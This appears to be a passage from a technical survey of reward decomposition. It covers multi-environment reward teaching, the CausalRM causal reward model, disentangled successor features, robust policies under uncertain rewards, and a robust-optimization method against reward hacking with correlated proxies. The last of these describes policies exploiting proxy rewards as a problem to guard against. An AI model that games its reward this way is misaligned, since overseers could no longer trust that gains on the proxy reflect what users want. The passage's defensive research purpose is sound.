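Sparse reward models favour decompositions in which few factors are active at once. Suppose a log records coffee on ten steps and mail on ten other steps. The original factors, coffee and mail, have 20 non-zero entries, while the mixed factors, coffee + mail and coffee − mail, have 40, so sparsity favours the original factors. If coffee and mail instead arrive together on ten steps, the original factors still have 20 non-zero entries, but the mixed factors have only ten because coffee − mail is always 0, so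 sparsity favours the mixed factors. Sparsity therefore tends to separate events that happen separately in the data, whether or not the user cares about them separately.

### Learning in several environments

If the factors are fixed and only the weights are unknown, changing the environment can help more than asking more questions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one environment may not be enough even with unlimited feedback. Suppose runs in a second environment can differ in a way that runs in the first never do, as when the robot's routes in the first never pass the ornament. Then some wrong set of weights agrees with every possible answer in the first environment, but not with every answer in the second.

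Some environments also reveal more than others about the same factors. In one example, two small grids contain the same two kinds of cell in different arrangements. All the weights that fit the best behaviour in the first grid also fit the best behaviour in the second, but the reverse is not true. A robot taught only in the second grid could therefore learn weights that fail in the first.

How much feedback narrows the weights also depends on its type. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, because each one implies that the demonstrated run is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can also rank runs with different starting points.

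Larian and colleagues turn this into a teaching algorithm. It first picks the environments that add the most new constraints on the weights, then picks questions within them. They tried it on 50 grid worlds and 50 small mazes with lava, holding out ten of each for testing. In the test grids, robots taught this way did as well as the best possible policy, whatever the type of feedback, and in the test mazes they did almost as well. Robots taught with the same number of randomly chosen questions did worse in both.

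The random method used slightly more environments, averaging 5.2 grids against 4.3 when teaching by demonstration, so the choice of environments and questions mattered more than their number. But the simulated teacher knew the true weights and made no mistakes, and the learner received the factors in advance. If it had to learn the factors, it could still learn mixtures of the true ones however many environments it saw, because mixed factors with matching weights give the same reward in every environment.

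### Separating causes from spurious features

Variation across environments can be more useful if some features change while people's reasons for preferring an answer stay the same. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to justify a reward model called CausalRM, which is meant to separate what makes raters prefer an answer from spurious features, such as length, that tend to accompany good answers.

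A language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. CausalRM converts this into two shorter lists, a causal one with 128 entries and a non-causal one with 512. The reward is a weighted sum of only the causal entries.

This layout doesn't keep length out of the causal list, so training adds several terms to the usual Bradley-Terry objective. One penalises the causal list for keeping information it doesn't need. Another requires a small network to reconstruct the original numbers from both lists together, so information missing from one has to go into the other. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal list, while the rest of the model is trained to make those predictions fail.

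Length is a problem because it helps predict which answer people preferred in the training data. The adversary therefore gives the model a reason to keep length out of the non-causal list, even though it belongs there. The objective alone doesn't explain why spurious features should end up in the right place, so the case for the method depends on its theorem and experiments.

The theorem assumes that the data come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features. The spurious features must vary enough that any representation affected by them would have a different distribution in at least one environment. The learned list must have the same distribution in every environment and contain everything needed to predict the reward. The true causal factors must contain nothing that isn't needed to predict it.

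The proof has two steps. First, if the learned list depended on a spurious feature, its distribution would change between some pair of environments, contrary to assumption. The list therefore depends only on the causal factors. Second, if the list gave two different settings of those factors the same value, it would be a shorter summary that still predicted the reward, so the factors would contain something superfluous, also contrary to assumption. Each setting therefore has its own value in the learned list.

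The theorem shows that the learned factors equal the true causal factors up to an invertible transformation, which can be any invertible matrix A or a nonlinear function. If the true factors are correctness and clarity, for example, their sum and difference satisfy the theorem equally well. The theorem therefore separates the causal factors as a group from the spurious ones, but it doesn't identify the individual causal factors.

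For a reward that is a plain weighted sum, the theorem may identify even less. Suppose the reward is the sum of correctness and clarity, each with weight 1. An answer that scores 0.8 on correctness and 0.5 on clarity earns the same reward as one that scores 0.5 and 0.8, so the difference between the two scores is superfluous for predicting the reward. The only list of factors with nothing superfluous has one entry, the total, so the theorem recovers the reward but not its factors.

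CausalRM's training also makes no use of separate environments, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds the causal group.

### Interventions on the learned reward

The experiments give better support. Yang and colleagues changed only the final answers in solutions to maths problems, making 700 correct solutions wrong and 700 wrong ones correct.

| Reward model | Reward fell when the answer became wrong | Reward rose when the answer became correct |
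|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| InfoRM (one compressed list, no split) | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% |

Testing both directions was important because an edited answer no longer agrees with the solution's working. A model that only penalized inconsistency would lower the reward whether the new answer was correct or incorrect. CausalRM usually raised the reward when the new answer was correct. About one edit in seven still failed to move the reward in the right direction.

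In another test, the researchers planted a spurious feature by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training dialogues. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%. Without the adversary, CausalRM scored 67.3% on the altered test, so the adversary seems to help in practice, even though it is unclear how it works.

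CausalRM's average reward also hardly varied with the length of the preferred maths solutions. Its standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods that target length specifically. This evidence is weaker than that from the edits, because the researchers sorted existing solutions by length rather than changing their length.

All these tests check how well the causal list as a whole matches preferences. They don't show what any of the 128 entries means, or whether a second training run would produce the same ones. An office worker could be more confident in the total reward, but would still have no weight labelled "correctness" to inspect.

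### Factors an agent can control separately

Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) give early evidence on separate control and transfer in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*. They call features disentangled if each describes an aspect of the world that can change independently of the others. Their method divides each feature's range into bins and defines one factor per bin, equal to 1 when the feature is in that bin and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a policy for reaching each bin and combines the policies by generalized policy improvement.

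Grimm and colleagues prove that if the best policy for each feature leaves the other features unchanged on average, the agent can reach any combination of bins by giving a weight of 1 to the desired bin of each feature and 0 to the rest. At every step, generalized policy improvement has the agent pursue whichever remaining feature it can move into its desired bin soonest, and doing so doesn't undo the features already in place.

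A few policies can therefore cover many goals. The researchers tested the method in a simple two-dimensional world with an agent and two objects, whose positions make six features. Each feature is divided into nine bins, so the agent learns 54 policies. A goal can set any of the nine bins as the target for each feature, or no target, which gives 10⁶ possible goals. The theorem's condition doesn't hold exactly here, though, because the agent has to stand on an object to drag it and so can't move an object without moving itself.

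The tasks included moving the agent to the left, and dragging the square to the top left and the circle to the bottom right. With the true positions as features, the agent almost immediately succeeded in at least half of its attempts at every type of task. An ordinary agent learning each task from scratch usually needed more than 400,000 steps to match what this agent achieved within about 50,000. The researchers also tried rotated versions of the positions, which mix the features. These still gave the agent a head start, but a clearly smaller one.

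This is consistent with the idea that mixtures are equivalent, because the researchers rotated the positions before dividing them into bins. A bin of the true vertical position is a horizontal strip, such as the top of the screen. After a 45-degree rotation, the bins are diagonal strips, and no combination of them makes up the top of the screen exactly. The rotation therefore changed which rewards the agent could represent, whereas multiplying the 54 factors by an invertible matrix would not have.

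The tasks also favoured the true positions, since every goal was a place such as the top or the left. Diagonal goals might have favoured the rotated features. The experiment shows that factors transfer well when they match how people describe new tasks, but the researchers supplied those factors by hand and left learned factors for later work.

### Acting well without the exact reward

A robot may not need to know the exact reward to behave well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider all the rewards that fit the feedback and choose the policy whose worst possible loss across them is smallest. When the task is to plan, the loss is the difference between the best achievable return and the return the policy earns. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most methods instead arbitrarily pick one reward that fits the feedback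 and act as if it were the true one.

Suppose the robot knows that coffee has weight 1 and that the weight on mail is between 1/3 and 1. Route A beats route B by about 0.18 if the weight on mail is 1/3, and loses to it by about 0.03 if the weight is 1. If the robot must choose between them, it should take route A, because that is at most about 0.03 worse than route B. Asking the user more questions about the weight on mail would hardly be worth their time.

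The ornament is a harder case. Suppose the weight on breaking it could be anything from −2 to 2, and a shortcut breaks it but allows an extra mail delivery worth 0.5. Ignoring discounting, taking the shortcut loses at most 1.5 (if the weight is −2), while refusing it loses at most 2.5 (if the weight is 2). The rule therefore has the robot break the ornament in case the user wants it broken. If the designer rules out positive weights, refusing loses at most 0.5, and the robot leaves the ornament alone.

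Lazzati and Metelli measure how uninformative the feedback is by the worst loss still possible after the best choice. This loss is 0.03 for the two routes and 1.5 for the ornament with the wide range, which suggests that the robot should ask before acting in the ornament case.

Mixing the factors doesn't affect planning, because the reward is the same. But people also want to read and edit rewards. If a designer removes the factor coffee − mail by setting its weight to 0, both deliveries become worth 0.75, which is more than mail was worth before. If coffee and mail are separate factors, setting the weight on coffee to 0 doesn't change the value of mail. A robust policy can compensate for an uncertain reward, but it doesn't give the designer factors that are safe to edit.

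Sometimes the designer has a reward but doesn't fully trust it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that this proxy has a known correlation ρ with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. They then look for a policy that does as well as possible under the worst reward with that correlation. If P is the new policy's average proxy reward and D measures how much its behaviour departs from the reference policy's, its true improvement over the reference policy is at least

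ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(D − P²).

P is measured in standard deviations of the proxy above the reference policy's average, and the improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true reward. D is the chi-squared divergence, a standard statistical distance, between the two policies' distributions of states and actions.

For example, suppose ρ is 0.8 and P is 0.5. If D is 0.5, the bound is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the new policy must be an improvement. If D is 1.25, the bound is 0.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so the new policy could be worse than the reference. The same gain on the proxy is weaker evidence of a real improvement when the new policy behaves less like the reference. The bound doesn't apply if the new policy does things that the reference policy never does, because the correlation provides no information about them.

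This rule maximises the worst return, whereas Lazzati and Metelli's minimises the worst loss, and the two can lead to different choices. With ornament weights from −2 to 2, the shortcut's worst return is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, compared with 0 for refusing it. A robot that maximised its worst return would therefore spare the ornament.

In another version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known factors. The worst-case reward is then a list of weights, most of them 0, which a designer can read to see where a policy is vulnerable. But these weights don't estimate what the user wants, and the guarantee no longer covers rewards that depend on other factors.

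The researchers report that their method had better worst-case returns in five environments than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. Their method maximises worst-case returns, so its higher average reward and lower variation across a wide range of correlations are more informative.

### The eight cases compared

The table compares the eight approaches to decomposing a reward. Its last column gives the meaning of "real" that the experiments came closest to testing. "Partial" marks experiments that checked only whether a method predicted people's choices or reproduced an expert's specification, because different factors could have passed the same test.

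| Case | Who supplies the factors | Who or what supplies the weights | How they combine | Meaning of "real" tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for chosen factors | Designer, sometimes with additions from a teacher or network | People's comparisons, demonstrations or corrections | Sum | Preference match (partial) |
| Successor features | Designer, or a network trained on experience | The task, or regression on rewards | Sum | Transfer to new weights |
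| Splitting a given reward | Designer, network or language model | Already included in each part | Sum | Separate control |
| Temporal-logic formulas | Designer or language model | Usually the designer | Sum of the rewards for true formulas | Preference match (partial) |
| Weighted temporal logic | Experts who write the formula | People's comparisons | Usually a weighted minimum | Preference match (partial) |
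| Successor features with an automaton | Programmer, or a network that learns propositions | Planning over the automaton | Sum within each automaton state | Transfer to new tasks |
| Named attributes and rubrics | Designers, experts or language models | A learned gate, experts or language models | Sum, sometimes scaled by correctness | Preference match (partial) |
| Factors found in preference data | Network | Comparisons, pooled or separate for each person | Sum | Transfer to new simulated users; preference match (partial) |
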